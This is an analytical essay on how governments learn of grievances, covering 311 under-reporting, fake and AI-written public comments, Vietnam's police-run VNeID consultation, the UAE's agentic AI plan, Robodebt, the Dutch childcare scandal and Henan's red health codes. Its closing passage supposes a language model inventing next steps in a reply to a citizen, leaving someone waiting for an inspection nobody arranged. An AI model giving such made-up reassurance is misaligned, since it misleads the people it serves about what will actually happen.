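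In 19,317 buildings, nearly 14 percent of the total, the model predicted a violation but nobody complained. These buildings clustered in neighbourhoods with higher unemployment, more minority residents and more people who spoke little English. In another 7,498 buildings, people complained although the model predicted no violation. Such buildings were most common in neighbourhoods such as the Upper East Side, where rents and incomes are higher.

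The estimate of silent buildings is probably too high. The model was right only 75 percent of the time, and the city had issued heating violations to 5 percent of the buildings over the study period, so many of the 19,317 may have had adequate heating. The training data could also be skewed. If inspectors mostly visit buildings after someone complains, a building where nobody calls will have a clean record however cold it gets.

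Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg (2024), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used repeat reports of the same incident to measure under-reporting without guessing which silent places had problems. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, so the speed at which others report it shows how readily residents of that area complain. They applied this method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 to two Chicago departments. Some neighbourhoods reported similar incidents three times as quickly as others, and the differences were related to residents' social and economic circumstances.

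Suppose two districts each have 100 flats without heating, but residents report 60 in the first and 20 in the second. A city that allocates 40 repair visits in proportion to complaints will send 30 to the first district and 10 to the second. A family without heating in the first district is then three times as likely to get it back, although both districts have the same need. If the city trains software on these records to predict where heating will fail, its predictions will favour the first district again next winter.

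A city can correct for some under-reporting. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Gabriel Agostini, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg, 2024) uses the fact that floods affect neighbouring streets together. If residents report flooding on all the streets around a block with no reports, that block is probably flooded too. The model predicted later flood reports in New York more accurately than models that treated a lack of reports as a lack of flooding, and using it to assign inspectors would have been fairer to poorer and non-white areas. This method works for floods and fallen trees, but inferring what silent people think about a tax would be much harder.

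Poorer people don't always complain less. China's national message board drew a disproportionate share of its petitions from outside the big cities. Who complains depends on the channel and on whether people have any other way to get help, so a government can't assume New York's pattern holds for its own hotline.

### When a letter costs almost nothing to write

The effort of complaining keeps some people silent, but it also gives officials information. A politician who received a hundred different letters about a school closure used to know that about a hundred people minded enough to give up part of an evening. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is informative because people who don't care won't bother to send it. It was never a fair measure of how much people cared, because giving up an evening is harder for a parent with two jobs than for a retired lawyer.

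Campaigners faked public comments before they had good language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The New York attorney general's report *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was behind more than 8.5 million of these, mostly in favour of repeal. Marketing firms had promised to find real supporters, but several fabricated people's consent instead. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names.

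Many of the fake comments repeated the same few texts, which helped investigators spot them. Language models remove this clue because they can write every letter differently. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would notice AI-written letters (*The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, 2023). They sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 legislators, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, then the leading language model. They used replies as a sign that an office had taken a letter seriously. Legislators answered both kinds of letter equally often on three issues, and answered the AI's letters only about two percentage points less often on the other three.

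That experiment is dated because it used GPT-3, which sometimes failed to sustain an argument for a full page. Current models don't have this problem, so even the small gap it found has probably closed. A reply doesn't show that a letter changed anyone's vote, but an office that can't tell which letters took effort can't give those letters more weight.

People have since begun to use AI routinely when writing to the authorities. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Weixin Liang and colleagues looked for statistical traces of AI in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and estimated that by late 2024 it had helped to write about 18 percent of the text. Most of these complaints presumably came from real customers with real grievances. AI use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, which suggests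 that it could help some of the people 311 lines miss.

Organised campaigns use the same tools. The air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, and its board rejected the plan in June 2025. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that the comments had come through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. Others may well have agreed with what was sent in their names, but when the board voted, it had no way of knowing how many did.

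The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* warns that masses of misleading contributions can skew a consultation. It also points out that AI works less well in some languages, so a government that uses AI to read submissions may undervalue those from linguistic minorities.

The damage is smaller for complaints that officials can check. If a hundred people use AI to report a burst pipe, an inspector can still go and look at the street. Officials can't verify an opinion about gas furnaces this way, and in policy consultations they have usually judged how strongly the public feels by the number of submissions and the effort people put into them. AI-written text therefore does less damage to the hotlines in Beijing and Singapore than to Singapore's online consultations.

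### Proof of identity

One defence is an identity-verified channel, which ties each submission to a person's official identity. It would have blocked the student's invented names in 2017, and it stops anyone from commenting a thousand times. But it can't make a submission a sign of effort again, because a verified citizen can still send a letter written by a campaign's software.

It may also make people less candid. Someone who already hides a dislike of the government, as Kuran describes, has more reason to hide it on a form that carries their name. The risk depends on who holds the records and what happens to critics. In Vietnam, the police hold these records, and the government has used the system for one of the largest consultations on record.

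### Vietnam's 280 million opinions

In May 2025 Vietnam's government published a draft amendment to the 2013 constitution that would abolish the district tier of local government and reorganise the Vietnam Fatherland Front, an umbrella body for organisations aligned with the Communist Party. The Party had already decided on both changes. The public had from 6 May to 5 June to comment, though ministries and provinces had to submit their summaries by 30 May. All 470 deputies present in the National Assembly voted for the amendment on 16 June, 43 days after the process formally began, according to The Vietnamese Magazine's *Việt Nam Has a New Constitution; 120,000 Households to Be Relocated* (2025).

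People could comment at meetings, in writing or on official websites, but the government strongly promoted VNeID, the digital identity app run by the Ministry of Public Security, which controls the police. Users logged in with a verified account, opened the draft and submitted their comments (Việt Dũng, 2025, *The Ministry of Public Security guides steps to contribute ideas*). The Ministry of Public Security then summarised the comments for the Ministry of Justice.

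The police also had to get people to use the app. On 8 May, a deputy minister told provincial police chiefs to have local officers "mobilize and guide" residents, with a target of 90 percent of people with verified accounts (Hương Nha, 2025, *Commenting via VNeID, 99% of people approve of amending the Constitution*). He also told the police to prevent any threats to security during the consultation. In Nghệ An province, the police asked departments to get Party members, civil servants and residents to comment, preferably through the app (Cao Loan, 2025, in *Nghe An Police*).

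Công an tỉnh Hà Tĩnh, the police force of another province, described its campaign in a conference paper. The force required every officer to study the draft and comment on it. Officers then followed the slogan "go to every alley, knock on every door, check every person", and promoted the campaign at markets, at schools and on TikTok. By the morning of 19 May, 170,448 people in the province had commented through the app. The force noted that this put the province tenth in the country, so provinces were evidently being ranked by turnout, much as Beijing ranks its street offices.

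More than 17.1 million people had used the VNeID app by 26 May, according to Việt Nam News' *Millions contribute to Constitution amendment via VNeID* (2025). By 29 May the number had passed 20 million, according to the justice minister in Vietnam Law Magazine's *Revising the Constitution in line with political system streamlining goals* (2025). The fullest official account, *More than 280 million public opinions on amendments to 2013 Constitution* in the Party's newspaper, Nhan Dan, reports 280,226,909 comments from all channels, 288,546 meetings and other events, and an approval rate of 99.75 percent.

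Vietnam has only about 100 million people, so the total can't be a count of individuals. In its reporting form, *Đề cương Báo cáo tổng hợp kết quả lấy ý kiến* (2025), the Ministry of Justice (Bộ Tư pháp) told agencies to count opinions separately for each of the draft's eight provisions, so one person who approved of the whole draft could count as eight opinions. This may explain the total, and it fits how the comments were distributed. The article on the Fatherland Front drew the most, but its 13.25 percent was barely more than an equal one-eighth share. If all 20 million app users were counted eight times, they supplied about 160 million of the opinions, and the rest came from meetings, paper forms and websites.

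Every proposed change received more than 99 percent approval, according to Việt Nam News' *Constitutional amendments receive over 280 million opinions* (2025), yet the government then recommended dropping one of them. The draft would have changed the rule that lets local councillors question chief judges and prosecutors, and the government proposed to keep that rule because feedback showed "broad support" for it. It also proposed to keep a requirement to consult residents before changing local boundaries.

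The consultation therefore did lead the government to respond to some objections on questions that matter to citizens. But officials must have learned of these objections from written arguments, many of them from ministries and provinces, because the approval figures showed support. The government set aside suggestions for amending other parts of the constitution, saying there was too little time.

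### Did AI sort the opinions?

There is no good evidence that the government used AI to process 280 million comments in a month. The volume alone doesn't show that it did, because software can add up approvals without analysing the text of the comments. In March 2025 a government order, Văn phòng Chính phủ's *Triển khai các nhiệm vụ của Chính phủ* (2025), required the police ministry to propose information technology that would shorten the time needed to collect and summarise opinions. The order doesn't mention AI, and neither do the instructions for using the app or the official account of the results. Nhan Dan describes a conventional process in which central bodies, 22 ministries and agencies, and 63 provinces sent in reports, and a working group at the Ministry of Justice combined them.

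The police ministry launched an AI assistant on VNeID to help people with administrative procedures, but only after the consultation had ended (Nhan Dan's *Public Security Ministry launches AI virtual assistant on VNeID app*).

AI played a small, documented part in the next big consultation, on draft documents for the Party Congress of January 2026 that set the country's direction for the following five years. Nhan Dan ran a website with a chatbot that helped people submit opinions. The police ministry managed comments sent through VNeID, and a Party commission compiled everything, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam seeks input on draft documents for 14th National Party Congress*.

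In VietnamPlus' *Collection of feedback on draft Party documents truly promotes democracy*, a senior Party official credits "the support of technology" and a systematic approach to classifying and selecting opinions. He says the best went to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. He doesn't say whether the technology included AI or how the best opinions were chosen.

Far fewer people took part this time. VOV's *Public consultation strengthens draft documents for 14th National Party Congress* reports that the app had recorded 2.1 million opinions by 6 November 2025, three weeks in. The Party official's final count was almost 14 million comments from nearly five million people. Index.vn's *VNeID records more than 9.3 million comments on XIV Party Congress documents* puts the app's share at 9.4 million comments from 3.3 million people, about a sixth of the number who had used it to comment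 on the constitution. A long political report is harder to comment on than eight provisions, but the drop also raises the question of how many people would have commented in May without a police officer at the door.

### What critics said in 2013

Vietnam also consulted the public on its constitution in 2013. *An Incomplete Social Contract* (Bảo Khánh, 2025) describes how officials used loudspeakers in every commune and sent vehicles to deliver feedback forms to households. VietnamPlus reported that the Ministry of Justice had counted opinions from 18 million people by mid-May 2013. A similar number used the app in 2025.

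The great difference was that many comments attacked the Party and large numbers called for an end to one-party rule, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vietnam* (2013). A group of petitioners published their own draft constitution. I-CONnect's *Petition 72* sets out their demands for a referendum, a longer consultation and an army that owed no loyalty to the Party. The National Assembly made very few changes to the government's text, and the new constitution tightened the Party's grip. But anyone who read the comments could see that some Vietnamese wanted a different political system.

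The banned opposition group Việt Tân (2013) ran a survey that year in which only 8 percent of respondents said they would tell the government they agreed with its whole draft. The respondents were not typical of Vietnamese people, so this figure is no better a guide to public opinion than 99.75 percent, and the two figures mainly show how much the result depends on who asks.

Two things besides the app had changed by 2025. The amendment covered only the structure of the state, so opponents of one-party rule had no provision on it to vote against, though agencies could record comments on other subjects. Criticism had also become more dangerous. *Vietnam* (2025), a briefing by the international human rights federation FIDH, reports more than 200 political prisoners. It says police arrested two men in Đồng Nai province in January 2025 for online comments about corrupt officials. The accusations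 included "abusing the right to complain", and the men faced up to seven years in prison.

### Agreement, pressure or question design?

People may have approved because they agreed, because they felt unable to object, or because the form steered them towards approval.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | 99 percent of the first 6,405 app users approved, before most of the police campaign | An anonymous survey with the same questions finds much less support |
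| Pressure | The police ran the app, set a 90 percent target and went door to door | Approval is just as high among people who could answer anonymously and had no visit |
| Question design | The ministry's form asked agencies for reasons only when people disagreed | Approval stays the same when some users, chosen at random, see a neutral form with a "no opinion" option |

Real agreement probably accounts for part of the result. Many people may like the idea of fewer layers of government, and few have strong views on the wording of Article 111. The early figures show that approval was already at 99 percent two days after the consultation opened, so door-to-door visits can't explain all of it. But 88 percent of those first users were men, which suggests that many were police officers or other officials. The ministry knew the share of men because it could break down opinions by age and sex,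 and users had good reason to think that it could also see their names.

There is good evidence that officials pressure people to take part, but less evidence that they pressure people to approve. An officer with a turnout target needs people to comment and may not care what they write. Even so, a farmer is unlikely to express disagreement while a policeman is showing him where to tap on the form.

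The evidence on question design is less direct, because the ministry's form was for agencies writing reports and may not match what users saw on their phones. How agencies counted qualified support could still have mattered. Nghệ An's police reported that most people "basically agree", and someone who basically agreed but wanted one clause changed would probably have been counted as approving.

It is hard to believe that agreement alone produced an approval rate this high. Nhan Dan admits that some people were confused or made mistakes with the app. If everyone in the country had supported every provision, but one answer in 200 had been mistakenly entered as "no", approval would have been 99.5 percent, which is lower than the reported rate. Most likely, many people did not mind the amendment, few who did mind saw any point in telling the police, and the process made approval the easiest answer.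 Nobody can tell from the total how large each group was.

Vietnamese internet users have been willing to criticise the government's plans for the same app. When the police ministry proposed in early 2026 to use VNeID to score and rank citizens, social media filled with doubt, anger and abuse, according to The Vietnamese Magazine's *Scoring Citizens via VNeID* (2026). In October, National Assembly deputies asked for a new digital identity law to limit data collection and give people control over their digital identities (Bạch Dương, *Đề xuất bổ sung quyền kiểm soát danh tính điện tử*, 2026). The scoring plan was more threatening than a reorganisation of local government, so the reaction to it can't be fairly compared with the 99.75 percent figure. Even so, officials who wanted to know what people disliked would have learned more from social media.

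A proper test would ask a random sample of citizens the same questions through the app and through an anonymous survey. The government could also learn a good deal from records it already has. It could compare approval before and after the police visited each commune, publish the reasons given in the roughly 700,000 comments that did not express approval, and compare approval across provinces. Vietnam cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34 in the same reform, so many people were about to lose their province's name or capital. If they approved the amendment as readily as everyone else, the app was probably not recording what they thought.

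## Who hears a complaint when software makes the decision?

When a Beijing resident reports an unauthorised building, software chooses which office handles the report, but an official still decides what to do. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its federal government's work within two years, including some of the decisions. Someone who disagrees with an agent's decision will need to find a person who can hear the complaint and change the decision.

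### What the official at the counter does

Suppose a widow applies for housing help a week late because her husband was dying in hospital. The official at the counter decides whether she qualifies, but he also hears an explanation that the form has no box for. He may bend the rule by treating her first phone call as the application. If she is the tenth person that month to miss the same deadline, he may warn his manager that it is too short.

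The American political scientist Michael Lipsky called such people street-level bureaucrats in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers deal with the public in person, never have enough time for everyone, and must use their judgement because no rule fits every case. The widow, for example, gets her exception only if the official believes her. Lipsky argued that these choices add up to the policy people actually experience, whatever the law states. He also wrote that overworked officials ration help by making people wait, favour clients who are easy to deal with, and fall back on stereotypes.

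*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) uses Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how computers took over decisions once made by officials who dealt with the public. A camera photographs a speeding car, a computer finds the owner's address, and the fine arrives by post without any official having looked at the case. In this "system-level bureaucracy", the lawyers and programmers who turn the law into code now exercise judgement once, in advance, for everybody. Most of the staff who still meet the public explain decisions or process objections.

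If the designers thought of hospital stays, the widow and everyone else in her position benefit, including people too shy to plead at a counter. Otherwise they all lose, and nobody she can speak to has the power to make an exception.

Leaders have their own reasons to prefer the system-level version. Jason Anastasopoulos, who studies public administration at the University of Georgia, gives one in an interview, Gultasli's *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*. Officials sometimes disagree with their leaders and act on their own views, but leaders can choose an AI system that matches their preferences. He thinks this harms the public because power moves to the top and decisions may come to reflect what leaders or software vendors want. A leader who replaces difficult officials with software also loses people who might have told him that a policy was failing.

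### Half of federal government in two years

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced after a Cabinet meeting that the federal government will move 50 percent of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). Ministries will adopt it in phases, with assessments before wider use. The target does not cover the administrations of the seven emirates, though Abu Dhabi has AI plans of its own.

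In May the Cabinet approved the first group of services. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* divides them into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Each ministry must form a team under its minister to carry out the change, and the government will train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop on using AI agents in strategy and policy work. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", which is hard to reconcile with the autonomous decisions promised in April.

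The full strategy followed on 25 November. Its targets include halving the time government operations take and improving the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90 percent (Gulf News, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). The Cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run their agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government named 17 technology partners for the platform two days later.

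Most people will use the programme through Mira, an AI assistant that answers questions and carries out transactions. Saseendran (2026) reports in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* that Mira will start with residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, and that the government wants every service on it by the end of 2027. These announcements don't give the share of operations that agents already run, so progress so far consists of plans, training and infrastructure.

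Sheikh Mohammed said the UAE government will judge ministers on "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. Beijing, by contrast, scores its offices on what residents report. A UAE minister could do well on speed by automating a service before anyone has worked out how to correct its mistakes. The quality criterion could prevent this, but only if the assessors count wrong decisions.

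### Can anyone contest an agent's decision?

The official announcements of April and May do not explain how a person can contest an agent's decision. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) does not explain this either, although it repeats that the systems will make decisions independently. The Cabinet has come closest by ordering a law on AI in healthcare that will cover legal liability and patients' rights. None of the targets that Gulf News lists for the November strategy is for reversing wrong decisions.

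These are press summaries, and the strategy itself or the new code for government services may go further. The UAE's 2021 data protection law gives people the right to object to automated decisions with legal consequences, but it exempts government bodies.

People in the UAE have other ways to complain. Ministries run call centres and online forms, and courts hear claims against the government. Callers to radio phone-in programmes raise problems with public services, and the ruler of Sharjah has sometimes phoned in himself to answer. The 40-member Federal National Council can question ministers, but it is advisory, and the rulers appoint half its members.

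The oldest route is the majlis, Arabic for "a place of sitting", where a ruler or another senior figure receives visitors. A citizen can ask for help with a debt or a house, or complain about an official, and the ruler can settle the matter on the spot because nobody below him can refuse. The visitor tells the story in person, as the widow did at the counter. But the ruler grants help as a favour, not a right, and his decision sets no precedent for others with the same problem. The majlis mainly serves citizens, who make up about a tenth of the population. Most of the rest are foreigners whose permission to stay usually depends on a visa tied to a job.

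Sheikh Mohammed has long checked on services himself. Saseendran recounts that he once visited service centres and ordered staff to remove the doors that separated them from customers. In 2019 he published a list of the five best and five worst centres in the country and had the managers of the worst replaced. This resembles Beijing's shame roll. It worked because each centre had a manager to replace, but a software agent has no such manager unless the government names one.

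Mira could be an excellent place to complain, since it will be available at all hours and in many languages. But Al-Ittihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, described it in a headline as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. If "exclusive" means that ministries will close their other channels, people whose requests Mira misinterprets would have to report the mistake through Mira itself.

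### The case for removing the counter

Many people would be glad never to visit a government office again. A Bangladeshi driver renewing his residency may need papers from several offices whose staff don't speak his language. Mohamed bin Taliah, an official at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, said at the launch event that people would no longer have to remember which office provides a service. They will explain what they need in their own language, and Mira will gather the documents. In a statement in the newspaper Al Bayan, Sheikh Mohammed gave the examples of a parent asking how a son is doing at school and a pensioner asking about a pension, neither of whom has much to gain from an official's discretion.

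Officials with discretion can also demand bribes by threatening to refuse a permit or lose a file, and they can serve their relatives first. *Building State Capacity* (2016), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, provides good evidence that technology can reduce such abuses. It reports a large randomised trial in India, in which biometric payment cards made payments to people on a public works scheme faster, more predictable and less corrupt, without making it harder to take part.

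The same researchers later tested a stricter identity check on food rations in another Indian state. It did not reduce theft, and people who had not linked their official identity to the scheme lost about a tenth of their benefits. Both trials concerned payments, not AI decisions, but they suggest that automation helps most where the rules are clear and the main problem is the person applying them. It can do harm when the rule itself is wrong for some people, and errors of this kind lasted a long time in two wealthy democracies.

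### Robodebt: a rule that was wrong from the start

From 2015, Australia's government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover what it thought were welfare overpayments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

For example, a student might receive benefits for half a year while earning nothing, then find a job and earn A$26,000 in the other half. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The software divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she reported no income. It therefore counts A$13,000 as unreported income. To clear herself, she must find payslips that may be several years old.

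*Robodebt*, published by the Australian Greens, who opposed the scheme, puts the number of people affected at 453,000. At the peak in 2017, the government sent 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts.

In 2014, when the robodebt scheme was still a proposal, an official named Tenille Collins expressed reservations about the lack of testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that the way they assessed income had not changed. A front-line worker, Ms Taylor, wrote back that Campbell was "being misled", The Canberra Times reported. Software can't give the kind of warning that street-level officials like Taylor can, but the scheme continued despite hers.

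Formal appeals did not stop the debt notices either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his decisions, and kept sending notices to everyone else. An appeal would have led to a public ruling. Because the government treated each complaint as a dispute about one person's payslips, it could correct a single debt without admitting that the method was wrong.

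Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse, received a notice that she owed A$4,000 from her student days. She told the inquiry that she skipped the welfare agency's complicated complaints process and went to the Federal Court in 2019 because she wanted "to prove on a larger scale that it was unlawful" (The New Daily, 2023). The government cancelled her debt before the court ruled. A second woman, Deanna Amato, then brought a case with legal aid lawyers, and in November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

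A royal commission, an official inquiry held in 2022–23, found that Christian Porter, the minister responsible in early 2017, could probably have ended the scheme by asking for legal advice on it, and that he had misled the public about the rate of complaints, according to The New Daily (2023). The head of the public service commission later found that Campbell had committed 12 breaches, including failing to respond sufficiently to criticism and whistleblowers, The New Daily (2024) reported. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

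Elections played a smaller part than one might expect. Voters returned the government in May 2019 while Robodebt was running, and it was a court case that stopped the scheme. The change of government in 2022 led to an explanation, because the opposition had promised a royal commission and set one up after winning, as the Prime Minister of Australia's own statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, points out. The Conversation credits the remedy to activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid.

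### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the courts themselves failed for years. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Officials accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error, often because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and demanded back the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 they used a risk-scoring program to select applications for checks. Amnesty International showed in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the program gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality.

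Officials made the final decisions here, so the scheme was not fully automated. But they often could not tell a parent why the program had selected her, and they believed the law required full repayment however small the mistake. Parents who objected waited months or years, and some received files with most of the text blacked out. Those who went to court usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

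The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017 and called for compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, gave her superiors similar advice that year, but they followed neither recommendation. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept publishing their findings, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed judges and parliament as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the following month.

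### Henan: red codes for bank depositors

In the Chinese province of Henan, officials abused the settings of software that worked as configured. During the pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to travel or enter public places, and a red code meant quarantine. In 2022, several rural banks in Henan froze customers' savings, and depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to keep them away.

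A guard at a railway station could see that a code was red but not why, and he had no power to change it. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that people with wrong codes had no workable way to appeal. The depositors were already in touch with one another, an advantage that the first Australians to receive debt notices lacked. They posted screenshots online and quickly worked out that the codes of healthy people with frozen accounts were turning red while their travelling companions' codes stayed green.

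Public anger followed, and within about ten days Zhengzhou's Party disciplinary body announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. It punished five officials. The national health authority then warned local governments not to change codes for reasons unrelated to the pandemic.

| Case | What people tried first | Why it failed | What forced a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Complaints, staff warnings, tribunal appeals | The government corrected single debts and kept the method | A court case, then an inquiry under a new government |
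| Dutch childcare benefits | Objections, the ombudsman, lawsuits | Officials and judges thought the law required full repayment | Journalists, persistent MPs and a parliamentary inquiry |
| Henan health codes | Showing a negative test or asking local officials | The officials who could change the codes had turned them red | Public anger, followed by Party discipline |

### Who would do this work in the UAE?

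The UAE has courts, but it has no political parties, its press does not campaign against the rulers' policies, and its national council cannot dismiss a minister. Pressure to fix a faulty agent would therefore have to come mostly from above, as it did in Henan. Such pressure can work quickly when a subordinate is to blame. The Party punished five local officials for misusing health codes, but the codes were national policy, and it kept them until it abandoned most pandemic controls that December.

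Agentic AI is the UAE rulers' own project, with a deadline and a ranking of those who deliver it. A minister who reported that an agent was wrongly refusing people would be admitting failure at the task the government is judging him on. Robodebt, which the government had counted on for savings, shows that similar incentives can silence officials even in a democracy. The UAE could reduce this danger by having agents checked by a body outside the ministries that adopt them.

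Some residents can also exert influence by threatening to leave, which Hirschman called exit. The UAE competes with other places for investors and skilled workers, and losing them would damage the results on which its legitimacy depends. If an agent wrongly refused a hundred company licences, somebody senior would probably hear about it soon. A cleaner with a recruitment debt can't threaten to move elsewhere, so mistakes that affect people like her could last much longer.

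### One percent of ten million

If software agents made 10 million decisions a year and got 99 percent of them right, that would be a good record for any office, but 100,000 people a year would still have a justified grievance. A ruler who heard 50 of them a day in his majlis, 250 days a year, would need eight years to hear the first year's complaints. By then, the following seven years would have added another 700,000.

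Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a choice between speed and error. Letting software act alone multiplies small error rates, while having people check everything creates a bottleneck. The size of the bottleneck depends on how many decisions people check. At half an hour each, reviewing all 10 million decisions would take nearly 3,000 full-time staff, but reviewing the 100,000 wrong ones would take about 30. Even if five times as many people objected, most of them mistakenly, 150 reviewers would be enough, a tiny fraction of the 80,000 employees the UAE plans to train. But relying on objections finds mistakes only if the people affected know they can object.

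The errors would probably not be spread evenly. Anastasopoulos uses the term "automated majoritarianism" for systems that serve average cases well but serve minorities and people in unusual circumstances poorly. For example, 95 percent of the 10 million cases might be ordinary, with an error rate of 0.2 percent, while the other 5 percent are unusual, with an error rate of 16.2 percent.

| Type of case | Decisions | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
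|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500,000 | 0.2% | 19,000 |
| Unusual | 500,000 | 16.2% | 81,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 1.0% | 100,000 |

The government can truthfully report 99 percent accuracy while wronging nearly one in six people with an unusual case. Robodebt closely fits this description, because its income averages were accurate for people with steady wages but wrong for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits.

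Anastasopoulos attributes the problem to predictions based on past data and statistical averages. This explanation applies less clearly to newer agents, which can read a widow's letter about a hospital stay and take it into account. Human officials also handle unusual cases badly, and Lipsky expected them to favour easy cases. But officials differ, so a person refused by one can try another. An agent's mistake affects everyone in the same position. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission called Robodebt "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed in place until somebody changed them. Fixing a rule also corrects the mistake for everyone, if somebody notices it.

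### What fewer complaints can mean

After a year of automation, a ministry may announce that complaints have fallen by half. The service may have improved, since an agent that renews passports overnight spares people the queue and the rude clerk. But people may also have lost the means to complain, because the counter has closed and the assistant treats every objection as a new application. The count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though other evidence can help. Porter's misleading statements about Robodebt show how useful a low complaint rate can be to a minister defending a bad scheme.

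| What to check | If the service has improved | If people cannot complain |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the agent's decisions | Reviewers find few mistakes | Reviewers find mistakes that nobody reported |
| Decisions that people did contest | Reviewers uphold nearly all | Reviewers overturn many |
| An anonymous survey of people whom the agent refused | Most knew how to object and saw no reason to | Many wanted to object and didn't know how |
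| Radio phone-ins, courts and the majlis | Complaints fall there too | Complaints move there |

Proactive services make silence even harder to interpret. When a government waits for applications, a person it turns down at least knows that she asked and got nothing. When software searches official records and offers help to people who seem to qualify, those it overlooks receive no refusal. A widow whose husband's death never reached the right database would not complain about missing a housing offer, because she would not know that anyone had made a decision about her.

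## Do people feel heard when software writes the reply?

Software will increasingly draft or polish the replies people get when they complain. In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2025) had a language model rewrite real exchanges between Chinese citizens and officials. Readers felt slightly more heard by the rewritten replies, although the cases themselves had not changed.

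### Warmer words, same case

The 20 exchanges came from China's national message board, with four each of service requests, policy questions, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote both sides. It made officials' replies clearer, politer and more sympathetic, and added reassurance where appropriate by explaining what officials were doing or what the citizen could expect. In citizens' messages, it identified the main concern, softened emotional or accusing language, and cut repetition.

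Each of 220 citizens then rated six replies, three original and three rewritten, after reading the messages that had prompted them. A separate group of 214 serving civil servants rated citizens' messages in the same way. None of the participants knew that AI had rewritten some of the texts. The table gives the average effect of the rewriting on a five-point scale, adjusted for characteristics such as age and education.

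| Citizens rating officials' replies | Change | Civil servants rating citizens' messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | +0.34 | Politeness | +0.52 |
| Satisfaction with the content | +0.28 | Respect | +0.39 |
| Trust in government | +0.27 | Clarity | +0.15 |
| Satisfaction with the empathy shown | +0.27 | Ease of replying | +0.13 |
| Feeling heard | +0.24 | Urgency | −0.07 (could be chance) |
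| Clarity | +0.11 | Empathy needed in the reply | −0.11 (could be chance) |

These gains are modest. The effect on feeling heard is equivalent to one reader in four rating the reply a point higher. Politeness rose about three times as much as clarity, so the model improved the tone of the replies more than the information in them.

Tone may not explain all of the gain. The model also had instructions to explain what would happen next, and a reply that does this seems to offer more than one that doesn't. In a real office, such explanations would be useful if they were true, but if the model guessed the next steps, a citizen could be left waiting for an inspection that nobody had arranged.

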